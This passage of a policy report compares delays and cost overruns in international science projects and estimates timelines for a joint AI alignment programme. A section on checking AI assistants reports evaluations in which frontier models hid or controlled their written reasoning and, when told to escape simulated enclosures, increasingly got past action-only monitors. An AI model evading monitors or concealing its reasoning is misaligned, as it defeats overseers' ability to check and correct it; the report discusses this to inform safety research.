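| CERN's founding | 2 years 2 months | 2 years 3 months | about 3 years | 5 years 6 months |
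| Large Hadron Collider | 10 years 9 months | 2 to 3 years | about 12 years | about 15 years |
| Space station, original partnership | 4 years 8 months | 10 years 2 months | 2 years | 12 years 8 months |
| Space station, from the invitation to Russia | 8 months | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years 8 months |
| Human Genome Project, from the 1990 plan | about 5 years | 6 months | 3 years 11 months | 12 years 6 months |
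| Human Genome Project, from full-scale sequencing | about 5 years | 8 years 11 months | 1 year 3 months | 4 years 1 month |
| Intelsat | 3 years 3 months | none | 1 year 2 months | 5 years 2 months |
| International AI Safety Report | not dated | not dated | 6½ months | 15 months |
| Network of safety institutes | 6 months | none | ready at the launch | no end point |
| Alignment Project | not known | nearly 7 months | about 5 months | no end point |

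Most of the large projects also missed their dates, and only the genome project clearly finished early. The table cannot show whether having partners caused the delays, because every project in it had partners.

### Evidence that partners add cost and delay

*Assessment of Impediments to Interagency Collaboration on Space and Earth Science Missions* (2011), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, provides the most direct comparison. It covers more than 100 American space missions launched between 1989 and 2009. Some belonged to a single US agency, some to several, and others had foreign partners that supplied a major part, such as an instrument or the body of the spacecraft. Costs and schedules grew most, relative to plan, in the missions with foreign partners and least in the single-agency missions.

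However, the shared missions were also more complex on average, according to the council's scores on 30 to 40 technical factors such as mass, power and pointing accuracy. Agencies tend to look for partners when a mission is too difficult or expensive to do alone. A fair test would compare shared and unshared missions of equal complexity, but the council did not report one.

Its conclusion about total cost is easier to accept. A mission's basic cost remains when a partner joins, and the National Research Council points out that the partners must also pay for duplicate management and for dealing with each other. Suppose a mission would cost one country $1 billion, or two countries $1.3 billion together. The partnership adds $300 million to the total, but each country pays $650 million if they split it equally, so both may still prefer it.

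Cost estimators have a rule of thumb for this effect, which is that development by N equal partners costs √N times as much as development by one. A design that one country could develop for €1 billion would cost seven partners about €2.65 billion (√7 ≈ 2.65), or about €380 million each. The rule fits the general pattern that adding partners raises the total cost but lowers each partner's share, but so would any power of N between 0 and 1. Estimators have almost no way to check which power is right, so the rule isn't a reliable way to predict ITER's cost.

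The National Research Council's nine case studies suggest that the type of partnership matters more than the nationality of the partners. Eight were partnerships between US agencies, and most of those ran late or over budget. NASA and the Department of Energy, for example, went through about 25 drafts of their agreement on the Fermi gamma-ray telescope, which launched about two years late and 12 per cent over budget. The only international case, the ocean-measuring satellite Jason-2, launched on time and on budget in 2008. It was the third in a series that the United States and France had built together, and each side supplied separate instruments. But simple arrangements did not always prevent overruns. The US weather agency, NOAA, only hired NASA to buy its GOES-R satellites, yet the expected cost rose from $6.6 billion to $7.67 billion while the number of satellites fell from four to two.

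The council advised US agencies to work alone unless a partnership had a compelling benefit, such as a skill that one of them lacked. For those that went ahead, it recommended an agreement with these features:

- a short list of achievable priorities, for a specific project and not a general programme;
- a lead agency where possible, with named people and not committees accountable for decisions;
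- a procedure for settling disputes, and a plan for leaving if costs get out of control;
- one body with authority to buy things, and one set of reviews;
- a clear benefit for every partner, and enough money to finish.

The committee based these conditions on its reading of its cases and its members' experience, not on a statistical test, but they fit the projects in the table fairly well. Intelsat met most of them through COMSAT, while ITER has seven agencies with separate buying authority. Jack Fellows, a former White House budget official, told the council that a programme's leaders also need direct control of 10 to 15 per cent of the total budget, or they cannot influence what the agencies do with the rest.

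NASA's rules for working with foreign partners help explain why in-kind contributions cause more trouble in some projects than in others. Traditionally, each country paid for its own contribution and no money changed hands. Each contribution was also as self-contained as possible, with a simple connection to the rest, so one country's budget problems did not immediately affect the others. ITER's members also pay for their own parts, but those parts are far from self-contained. In-kind contributions are probably a serious handicap only when the parts depend heavily on each other.

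### Why agencies make joint programmes expensive

Dwyer (2014), in *The Cost of Jointness*, repeated the council's comparison using 79 uncrewed NASA programmes. She found 21 per cent more cost growth in the joint ones, a statistically significant difference. Her joint group included 15 programmes shared between US agencies and 16 with foreign partners. She also cited a study of 84 American defence programmes in which the joint ones broke their schedule limits 8.6 times on average, against 4.6 for the others.

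Dwyer argues that agencies value the power to make their own decisions, which depends on having their own budget, experts and mission. A joint programme takes away some of each, so an agency tries to recover control, perhaps by insisting on its own requirements or a larger role in management. Its partners then lose control and respond in the same way. Each round slows decisions, and the design grows until it satisfies every agency's requirements. Dwyer quotes an estimate from a handbook for managers of joint programmes that decisions in these programmes take at least a third longer.

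Her main example is NPOESS, a system of weather satellites. In 1994 Bill Clinton told NOAA and the Department of Defense to combine their separate satellites, which was supposed to save $1.3 billion. Dwyer, Selva and colleagues report in *Exploring the Trade-offs of Aggregated versus Disaggregated Architectures for Environmental Monitoring* that by the time Barack Obama cancelled the programme in 2010, its expected cost was about $7.4 billion above the 2002 baseline. Yet when they modelled thousands of possible designs, putting several instruments on a shared satellite was cheaper on average than giving each its own. So sharing was not obviously a mistake, and much of the trouble probably came from how the agencies did it.

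Science Trends' *Examining Increased Costs Associated With Joint Government Programs* suggests giving authority to the agency that also has the mission, the budget and the expertise, at every level from engineers to administrators. This is sensible but hard to do when several governments each want authority in return for their money.

Dwyer's three detailed cases were all American, and she chose only programmes whose costs had grown, so the cases show how rivalry between partners can raise costs but not how often it does. Countries seem likely to behave the same way, because they guard their independence at least as carefully as agencies do.

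### Evidence that partners need not slow the work

In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, Hartley and Braddon (2014) tested the common belief that defence and aerospace projects become inefficient with more than two countries. They found no evidence that having more partners lengthened development. They reached a similar conclusion from a comparison of Airbus, a European joint venture, with its American rival Boeing.

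This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Hartley and Braddon had trouble getting good data and describe the sample in their regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with another) as limited. It is easy to miss a moderate effect in a small sample. Suppose each additional partner added 5 per cent to development time, while ordinary technical problems made similar projects differ by 50 per cent. A researcher with a couple of dozen projects would probably not detect the effect of adding partners.

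Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. Joint European defence programmes often lose a great deal of time before they start, while governments agree on requirements, delivery dates, funding and shares of the work. Once development begins, their delays are at most slightly longer than those of national programmes for similar equipment. Technical complexity predicts delay better than the presence of partners does. Heuninckx worked for OCCAR, which manages joint European weapons programmes, and some of his comparisons are old, but he relies largely on outside research and British auditors.

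If he is right, partnership should mainly lengthen the time it takes to reach agreement, which fits the long negotiations over ITER and the Large Hadron Collider. His view may also explain why partnerships look worse in the American studies, which measure growth against what was promised and do not compare equally complex missions. A joint project can overrun a very optimistic schedule by a wide margin and still take no longer than a national one would have.

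Fair return can do more serious harm. Heuninckx cites estimates that it can add between 33 and 100 per cent to a programme's cost, depending on how strictly governments apply it. OCCAR reduces the harm by balancing each country's work against its payments across all OCCAR programmes and over many years, so a firm can win a contract on merit and another country can receive its share later. A single new programme could at least balance the shares over its whole life instead of in each phase.

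### Large projects led by one country

A project run by one government can also go over budget. The Superconducting Super Collider, the American rival to the Large Hadron Collider, was to be an 87-kilometre ring in Texas. The official cost estimate rose from about $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $8 billion, and some outside estimates were above $11 billion. The United States had hoped for large foreign contributions but received few. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent.

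Partners might have made the project harder to cancel. The National Research Council found that international collaboration is especially good at protecting projects from sudden political and budgetary changes, and gave the space station as an example. But a project that is hard to cancel may also continue long after it has become a poor use of money.

The James Webb Space Telescope exceeded its budget by even more, 450 per cent, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. An independent panel found in 2010 that its budget had never reflected the most probable cost and had too little in reserve each year. NASA then produced a new plan costing $8.8 billion, according to the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017). Europe and Canada contributed to Webb, but NASA led it and paid for most of it, and the panel's explanation concerns NASA's budgeting rather than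 its partners.

Overrun figures like Webb's depend heavily on the starting point. If a cost of $8.8 billion is 450 per cent over the original figure, that figure was about $1.6 billion. The National Academies warn that many early figures for NASA missions are not proper estimates, and prefer to measure from when NASA formally commits to a mission. That is fair to the engineers, but less useful to a government that has to decide before that commitment.

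The same problem affects averages. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) found that estimates of average cost growth on NASA missions ranged from 23 to 77 per cent across studies, though the highest figure is a median. The studies covered different missions and started counting at different points. For the Chandra X-ray telescope, one study reported growth of 5 per cent, another a saving of 2 per cent and a third growth of 194 per cent. The third measured growth from the start of the project to 1992, before NASA scaled back the telescope.

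| Project or group | Cost overrun | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, American share | 10 per cent under | estimate given to Congress |
| 40 NASA missions | 27 per cent on average | start of concept development |
| Large Hadron Collider, materials | about 30 per cent | first budget |
| Space station, American share | probably 50 to 150 per cent | forecast of 1993 |
| Large projects of all kinds | 62 per cent on average | usually the decision to build |
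| 29 NASA missions | 77 per cent (median) | first appearance in NASA's budget |
| ITER, American share | about 250 per cent | estimate of 2005 |
| Webb telescope | 450 per cent | early estimate |

The figures for the collider, the station and ITER include inflation, so they look somewhat worse than they should. Even so, the international projects don't stand apart from other large projects, since the collider did better than average and ITER did much worse. Many of the NASA missions also had foreign partners, so the comparison is rough at best.

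Bent Flyvbjerg assembled a database of more than 16,000 large projects of all kinds in 136 countries. Strategy+business reports that 91.5 per cent of them went over budget, over schedule or both. The size of the overruns is very uneven. Among information technology projects, 18 per cent had overruns above 50 per cent, and those averaged 447 per cent. These projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the average for the whole group (0.18 × 447). NASA's overruns are also concentrated in a few projects. In the set of 40 missions, 11 caused 80 per cent of the total growth, while about half stayed below 15 per cent. In 2026 GAO reported combined overruns of nearly $4.7 billion on NASA's major projects, almost three-quarters of it from the Orion crew capsule. A planner who budgets for the average overrun will therefore usually set aside too much, and occasionally far too little.

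*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the root cause of overruns is bias, both honest optimism and deliberate understatement, rather than complexity or changes of plan. Its critics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure overruns from when the contract is signed, which gives smaller figures. The cases at least partly support Flyvbjerg. ITER's managers kept a schedule that their own staff did not believe, and CERN proposed a collider with a third of its magnets missing partly to get governments to commit. International projects may be particularly prone to such bias because supporters must persuade several treasuries at once.

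### How a project can stay on budget by doing less

The US National Science Foundation, which pays for telescopes and other large research facilities, has had a "no cost overrun" policy since its budget request for 2009. A project's initial budget must include a reserve to cover every foreseeable risk. If the reserve runs out, managers generally have to reduce the project's scope before the foundation will authorise more money.

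Suppose a network of 20 observing stations has a budget of $400 million, or $20 million per station, and the price then rises to $25 million per station. Under a strict cap, the managers build 16 stations and report no overrun, although each station costs 25 per cent more than planned and researchers get a fifth fewer. The cap encourages careful estimates and protects other projects from one that goes badly. But a comparison of costs alone would count this network as a success.

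By December 2017 the policy covered seven projects. GAO's *Revised Policies on Developing Costs and Schedules Could Improve Estimates* (2018) found that five had fallen behind schedule or become more expensive since construction began. Two of the five had done both and had also reduced their scope. Under the policy, the foundation required the cuts to one of these two, a network of ecological observatories. The cap therefore limited overruns but did not eliminate them.

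Every large project meets surprises, and has to respond by spending more, taking longer or doing less. CERN's budget was nearly constant, so a shortage of money led to delay. The genome project kept to its date partly by leaving out the most difficult regions. A programme that promises a fixed cost and a fixed date can respond to surprises only by changing its scope.

### The projects that never began

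Physicists completed a detailed design for the International Linear Collider, a proposed particle accelerator, in 2013. Its supporters hoped that Japan would host it, but more than ten years later no government had committed to building it. Studies of cost overruns and delays don't include the project, because it has no approved budget or schedule to exceed. It is still a clear example of an international project moving slowly.

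This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a sample makes it unrepresentative. It could have a large effect on the estimate of agreement time. The six large projects took a median of just under five years to reach agreement, counting the space station once, from Reagan's proposal. Adding four proposals that had each gone more than ten years without agreement would raise the median to over ten years. Nobody knows how many such proposals there have been, partly because many end in private conversations.

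Military purchasing gives a rough idea of how often joint projects fail. *Joint Procurements in Building National Defence* (Kanniainen and Lehtonen, 2018) lists 11 recent attempts by European countries to buy existing equipment together. Governments cancelled three of them, and some of the others lost members. These purchases were far simpler than building a laboratory, since the equipment needed little or no development. The list also comes from announcements in a defence magazine, so it leaves out attempts that failed before anybody announced them.

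Even among completed projects, the record is probably too favourable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that well-run projects tend to keep better data, and that managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold data or choose the most flattering estimate. This bias affects national projects too, but international projects also enter the record only if several governments first agree to them.

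### What the fast projects had in common

Several features distinguish the fast projects (CERN's founding, Intelsat and full-scale genome sequencing) from the slow ones (the Large Hadron Collider, the space station and ITER).

| Case | When work began | Who controlled most of the money | Technology at the start | Could part of it be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's founding | before the permanent treaty | the laboratory | one proven accelerator, one new | yes |
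| Intelsat | before the interim agreement | COMSAT | an existing satellite design | yes |
| Genome sequencing | without a treaty | two main funders | proven by a pilot phase | yes |
| Large Hadron Collider | under CERN's existing treaty | the laboratory | new magnets | partly, at reduced energy |
| Space station | before the full agreement of 1998 | NASA | partly proven on Mir | partly, during assembly |
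| ITER | before the treaty, but only on design | seven domestic agencies | first of its kind | hardly |

The number of members explains little about a project's speed. Twelve states founded CERN, and Intelsat had 68 members by 1969, while ITER has seven. Speed probably depends more on how many members have to agree before the next task can begin. Central control of the money helps reduce that number, but it is not enough, since the collider and the station had it too.

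The order of the projects from fast to slow best matches whether their parts could be used before the whole was finished. This is a plausible cause of speed, because a late part then delays only itself. The match is partly circular, since a project that can use its first part will have a short time to first result almost by definition, but the time to goal shows a similar pattern. Technology matters as well, since the genome centres became fast only after years of work on maps and methods.

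Early work under temporary terms saved time at CERN and Intelsat, where it led directly to construction. ITER's partners were also designing their machine long before they signed a treaty, but they had to redesign it after the United States withdrew, so early work is not a reliable sign of speed.

Other explanations fit the six cases just as well. All three fast projects were relatively cheap. They also had rivals: Brookhaven's accelerator, the Soviet space programme and Celera. The three slow projects had no comparable competitor for most of their construction. Six cases are too few to show which of these features made the projects fast, especially when several occur together.

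Chance could easily produce such a pattern. There are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six, so a feature that occurs in three cases but has nothing to do with speed has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three fast ones exactly. Somebody who tries ten such features, each independent of the others, has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), and historians can think of far more than ten.

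Events within a single project are often better evidence than patterns across several. For instance, the wait for the Zvezda module makes it fairly certain that depending on one partner for an essential part delayed the space station. No similar event isolates the effect of having seven partners instead of two, or of having partners at all.

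## How far alignment research resembles these projects

Alignment research differs from the earlier projects in ways that both speed it up and slow it down. It needs very little construction, and AI models can already do part of the work. But researchers have no agreed way to tell when they have succeeded, the models they study change every few months, and the companies that own those models have reasons to keep them private.

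### How much of the work can run in parallel

Extra partners speed up a project only if they can work at the same time. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) uses "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a problem and work on the parts simultaneously. More funding produces progress when the surface area is large, but when it is small, hiring more people makes little difference because the field has to wait for a series of theoretical breakthroughs.

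In 1932 nobody could have listed the problems that had to be solved to build an atomic bomb. Levin and Maas think that even spending 40 per cent of American GDP would probably not have produced one by 1935. By 1942 physicists knew what the problems were, such as separating isotopes and shaping the explosives, and different teams could work on each one.

They also compare how much governments have spent on large projects:

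| Project | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo, at their peaks | 0.4 per cent of US GDP, equivalent to about $80 billion in 2020 |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion |
| ITER, as forecast in 2020 | just under $2 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider | $475 million |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million |
| LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory | less than $33 million |

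The Manhattan Project and Apollo had a strategic urgency that the other projects lacked. Levin and Maas were writing about a race to build AGI, but a government that was frightened enough could spend as much on alignment. Whether the spending got results would depend on how much useful work there was for extra people and money to do. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI, but the science was far too primitive for the money to help.

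Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, puts a number on the benefit of sharing work. If p is the share of the work that teams can do side by side, and N is the number of equal teams, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a programme would take one team ten years, and 80 per cent of the work can be divided among ten teams. The other 20 per cent still takes two years. The divided part shrinks from eight years to 0.8, so the programme finishes in 2.8 years, about 3.6 times as fast as with one team. A thousand teams would still need slightly more than two years, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of five.

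| Share of the work that teams can divide | Speed-up with ten teams | Limit with any number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 times | 20 times |

These figures are optimistic, because the law ignores the time that teams spend coordinating.

Nobody has measured p for alignment. The Alignment Project's 60 grants suggest that it is high, since a group studying the insides of a model doesn't have to wait for a group designing tests. But the 60 projects may not add up to one solution, even if they can run at the same time. Some alignment work has to be done in a fixed order. Chen, Kalai and Xi proved that a person could check a very long task from a small sample, but they left practical experiments for later, and a company would want to see the results of those before relying on the method. Other experiments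 have to wait until a particular model exists. Researchers can imitate a model that is more capable than its supervisors, for instance by using weaker supervisors, but they cannot be sure the imitation is good until they have the more capable model.

p probably varies a great deal within the field. Many teams can look for faults in current models at the same time, but a general theory of how to make models reliable, if one is possible, might depend on a few people having ideas in the right order. Extra partners should therefore shorten the time to first result more than the time to goal.

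### Computing power instead of construction

Much of the delay at ITER and the Large Hadron Collider came from making, inspecting and assembling new kinds of parts. Alignment research involves almost no work of this kind. Levin and Maas point out that computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics, so an AI project can spread across many places. The Alignment Project's researchers already work in different places, using cloud computing provided by its backers.

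Loaned computing time is an in-kind contribution, like ITER's components, but it carries less risk. If one member's supercomputer is late or busy, researchers can often run the experiment on another, whereas ITER's assembly crew cannot substitute another component for a missing piece of the vacuum vessel.

If the members do lend their computers, set-up should take months rather than years. That saving disappears if they decide that the programme needs its own secure data centre, perhaps because companies won't release a frontier model's weights to anything less secure, since the programme would then have to wait for construction.

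### No agreed test of success

The genome centres could count finished bases and errors, and CERN's physicists knew what evidence they needed for the Higgs boson. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure. Testing a model many times gives only limited assurance. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than about 1 per cent of the time. At a 1 per cent failure rate, an agent that takes a million actions would still fail about 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true if it can recognise a test.

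Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. They base this on evaluations of public models.

Measuring output helped the genome project, whose funders gave more work to the centres that produced the most. Without such a measure, funders of alignment research would have to rely on expert judgement, which a member could easily dispute if its researchers lost money. The programme might also declare success too early or continue indefinitely.

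A narrower goal would let everyone see whether the work was on schedule. A programme might, for example, promise a monitor that catches 95 per cent of planted acts of sabotage by AI agents from three different companies, though meeting that goal would not solve alignment. The time to first result need not be much longer, but the time to goal will depend partly on how ambitious a goal the members set.

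### A subject that keeps changing

ITER's physicists can spend 20 years on a machine and the laws of plasma physics will stay the same. An alignment researcher who starts a two-year study of a frontier model will usually finish after its developer has replaced it. Some results, especially mathematical ones, still apply to later models, but others depend on features that those models may lack.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It adds that risks now appear earlier, during development. Researchers who see only finished models would miss that stage.

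If new models make alignment harder while researchers work on it, a reliable method could take longer to reach. For example, researchers who are 30 units of progress away and advance 10 units a year need three years. If new models add 4 units to the problem each year, the researchers gain only 6 and need five years. If new models add 10 units a year, the researchers never reach a reliable method. The units are imaginary, but the real forecast is equally sensitive to the difference between the speed of research and the speed at which the problem grows.

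### What AI assistance does to speed

AI models are changing both speeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports on research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of these tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

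METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the effect on a company's overall progress. Staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

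Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that each researcher must be getting much more than twice as much done:

1. A model's abilities depend on its training methods and on the computing power that goes into training. Computing power does not explain the acceleration, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the first has accelerated, it must have accelerated by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
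3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess is a tenfold speed-up, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

A joint programme would probably gain less than that. Under the same model, if its researchers worked ten times faster but had no more computing power for experiments, the research would go only about three times faster (√10 ≈ 3.2). The limit might tighten later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling shows that a shortage of computing power doesn't stop such gains almost immediately, but that it could still stop them eventually.

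Unlike adding partners, however, this kind of help can also speed up the sequential steps, so the ceiling in Amdahl's law doesn't apply in the same way. Cotra compares this help to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In the earlier example, ten teams cut a ten-year programme to 2.8 years. If AI also doubled the speed of every step, they would finish in 1.4 years.

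AI assistance is expensive, however. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of it a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, roughly the size of an average Alignment Project grant. A programme that budgeted only for salaries and experiments would work much more slowly than the companies.

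The bigger question is whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up AI development. In the imaginary example, suppose AI doubles the pace of development, so the problem grows by 8 units a year instead of 4. If alignment researchers still advance 10 units a year, they need 15 years instead of five. If their pace doubles too, they need two and a half years.

METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and alignment has fewer such tasks than ordinary AI development does. So the gain for alignment will probably be smaller, though nobody has measured it.

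### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Any step that AI doesn't accelerate limits the total gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double their output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and judge results themselves, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title.

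The same reasoning applies to research as a whole. If AI speeds up producing ideas and running experiments, but people still have to check the results, checking will take up a growing share of the time.

Alignment researchers may also be unable to trust an AI assistant. A subtle mistake that a model makes in a chemistry project will usually show up in the laboratory, but one it makes while designing a test for future models could go unnoticed until those models are in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists AI safety research among the high-stakes settings for AI agents, alongside critical infrastructure and financial services.

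Supervising such agents is getting harder. Developers often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning, the text it writes while planning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In tests where AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In May AISI had predicted that oversight would weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

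Suppose a study takes ten months, with six spent on ideas, code and experiments and four on checking. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the study takes 4.6 months, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. If checking then takes 50% longer because the researchers trust the AI less, the study takes 6.6 months and the speed-up falls to about 1.5 times. Better checking methods would therefore speed up the rest of the programme, which is a good reason to work on them first. Governments could also usefully share research on these methods, since they would all have to check the same companies' models.

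### Secrecy and company ownership

METR's assessment of Anthropic also shows how much of its records a company will share. METR received data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this data "highly sensitive". But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

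METR could still publish its main conclusions, so outsiders can get useful results within a few months under such terms. Those terms would be harder for a research programme to accept, because scientists build on each other's work by examining the details, and a laboratory in another country can do little with a conclusion if it cannot see the evidence.

Governments could compel companies to disclose more. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But a subpoena would give the evidence to only one government, which might have reasons not to share it.

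Companies also cannot easily share their alignment work and keep the rest secret, because the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a safety technique and also made models much more useful. Any company that finds the next such method will have a commercial reason to keep it secret. Secrecy mostly lengthens the time needed to reach an agreement, because lawyers must settle who may see what, but it can also slow the research afterwards.

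### What the United States and China could share

Rivalry between governments makes access harder still. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers in sharing safety research with a rival. It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They then use these dangers to assess four areas of research:

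| Area | Judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much computing power a training run used | Easier to share | It can confirm existing claims without improving a model, though inspectors may see sensitive equipment |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents | Easier to share | They mostly write down what both sides know, though countries may push rules that favour their own firms |
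| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Harder to share | A rival could use it to build its own models, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations of models | Harder to share | They can reveal secrets, or techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities |

Some topics within the harder areas are safer. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in testing the systems that monitor AI models than in testing the models themselves. They also see little risk in basic research on what makes an evaluation reliable, or in tests for false and biased answers.

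They do not assess interpretability or new training methods, which are central to alignment. By their criteria, training methods are probably among the hardest topics to share, because a better method is also likely to improve the rival's products. A programme that included China could therefore start with ways of checking AI systems and keeping agreements about them, while allies worked separately on training methods.

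American and Chinese scientists have gone further in working together on AI than their governments have. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it kept that position in later years, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. The two governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

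A country can also share a safety method without a joint programme. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It could do this because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing an alignment method in the same way would avoid years of negotiation, if the method were as easy to separate from the technology around it.

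### The objection that enforcement is the bottleneck

The campaigners who want a treaty and an inspectorate instead of a joint laboratory think faster research would achieve little, because a research centre with no power over companies would not change their incentives.

The campaigners add that technical detail often follows political agreement. The European Union passed its AI Act before experts had defined every threshold in it. Governments agreed in principle to protect the ozone layer, then tightened the controls over the following years as expert reviews came in.

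*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He presumably doesn't expect research alone to be enough.

The ozone comparison is limited because inspectors already knew how to measure the chemicals that governments wanted to restrict, while nobody can yet measure whether a model is aligned. AISI states that alignment is not solved. Governments could enforce a cap on computing power by counting chips, but they would need a reliable way to detect deception before they could enforce a ban on models that deceive their supervisors. Some of the rules that campaigners want therefore depend on unfinished research.

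Diplomats and researchers could also work at the same time, though they would compete for ministers' attention. If the rules took five years to negotiate and the research took three, finishing the research a year sooner would not bring enforcement forward. If the research took longer than the negotiations, any delay in the research would delay enforcement. The objection is right that predicting when research will finish is not enough to predict when companies will use it.

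### One centre or a loose network

Researchers also disagree about whether alignment needs a central institution. Supporters of a bottom-up approach argue that researchers haven't yet agreed on what the problem is, so an official goal would probably be too narrow and could leave everyone unprepared for a danger that the people who set it had not imagined.

A joint alignment programme would start with small collaborations between theorists, engineers and policy specialists, each working on a specific question. One group might examine a single assumption in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Groups that did useful work would link up and ask governments for shared funding and equipment once they knew what they needed.

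A simple probability calculation gives this proposal some support. Suppose each approach to alignment has a 10 per cent chance of working. A centre that backs three approaches has a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>), while a network that tries ten has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). This assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, and that ten small efforts are each as likely to work as three large ones. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, approaches that all rely on reading a model's written reasoning would all become less effective if models stopped writing it down.

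A network can also start sooner, since nobody has to choose a site, and scientists from rival countries can write a paper together without waiting for a treaty. But many university researchers would keep working on whatever their disciplines reward. A loose group would also struggle to negotiate with a company that wants one party to be responsible for guarding its model. The genome project got its best results by concentrating work at a few centres, but only after years of trying out methods, and its product was easy to measure.

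The two designs can be combined. A small central office could negotiate access to models, buy computing power and run a secure facility for the few experiments that need one, while researchers elsewhere did everything else. The open research could begin within months under ordinary grants, without waiting for agreements with the companies.

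## A worked estimate of the time a joint programme would need

Depending mostly on how governments set it up, a joint alignment programme might produce its first useful result within a year or take almost thirty. Three designs cover most of that range:

- A *treaty organisation* has its own staff and secure data centre, and starts work only after its members have signed a permanent treaty.
- An *interim programme* starts under a temporary agreement, with one lead manager, as Intelsat did under COMSAT.
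- A *network* links institutes that already exist, under common rules for sharing results like those of the genome project.

Suppose several governments open serious talks in January 2027. Researchers proposed joint programmes years earlier, but governments have made too little progress on a large one for those years to count.

### Where the numbers come from

Each value is either the actual duration of a past project or an assumption.

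| Design | Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Agreement | 3 years 7 months, CERN's convention | 4 years 8 months, space station | 21 years, ITER |
| | Set-up | 1 year, assumed | 2 years 3 months, CERN's founding | 4 years, ITER |
| | First result | 1 year 3 months, genome sequencing | 2 years, assumed | 3 years 11 months, genome project from 1990 |
| Interim programme | Agreement | 8 months, Russia's entry to the station | 2 years 2 months, CERN's provisional council | 3 years 3 months, Intelsat |
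| | Set-up | none, Intelsat | 7 months, Alignment Project | 2 years 3 months, CERN's founding |
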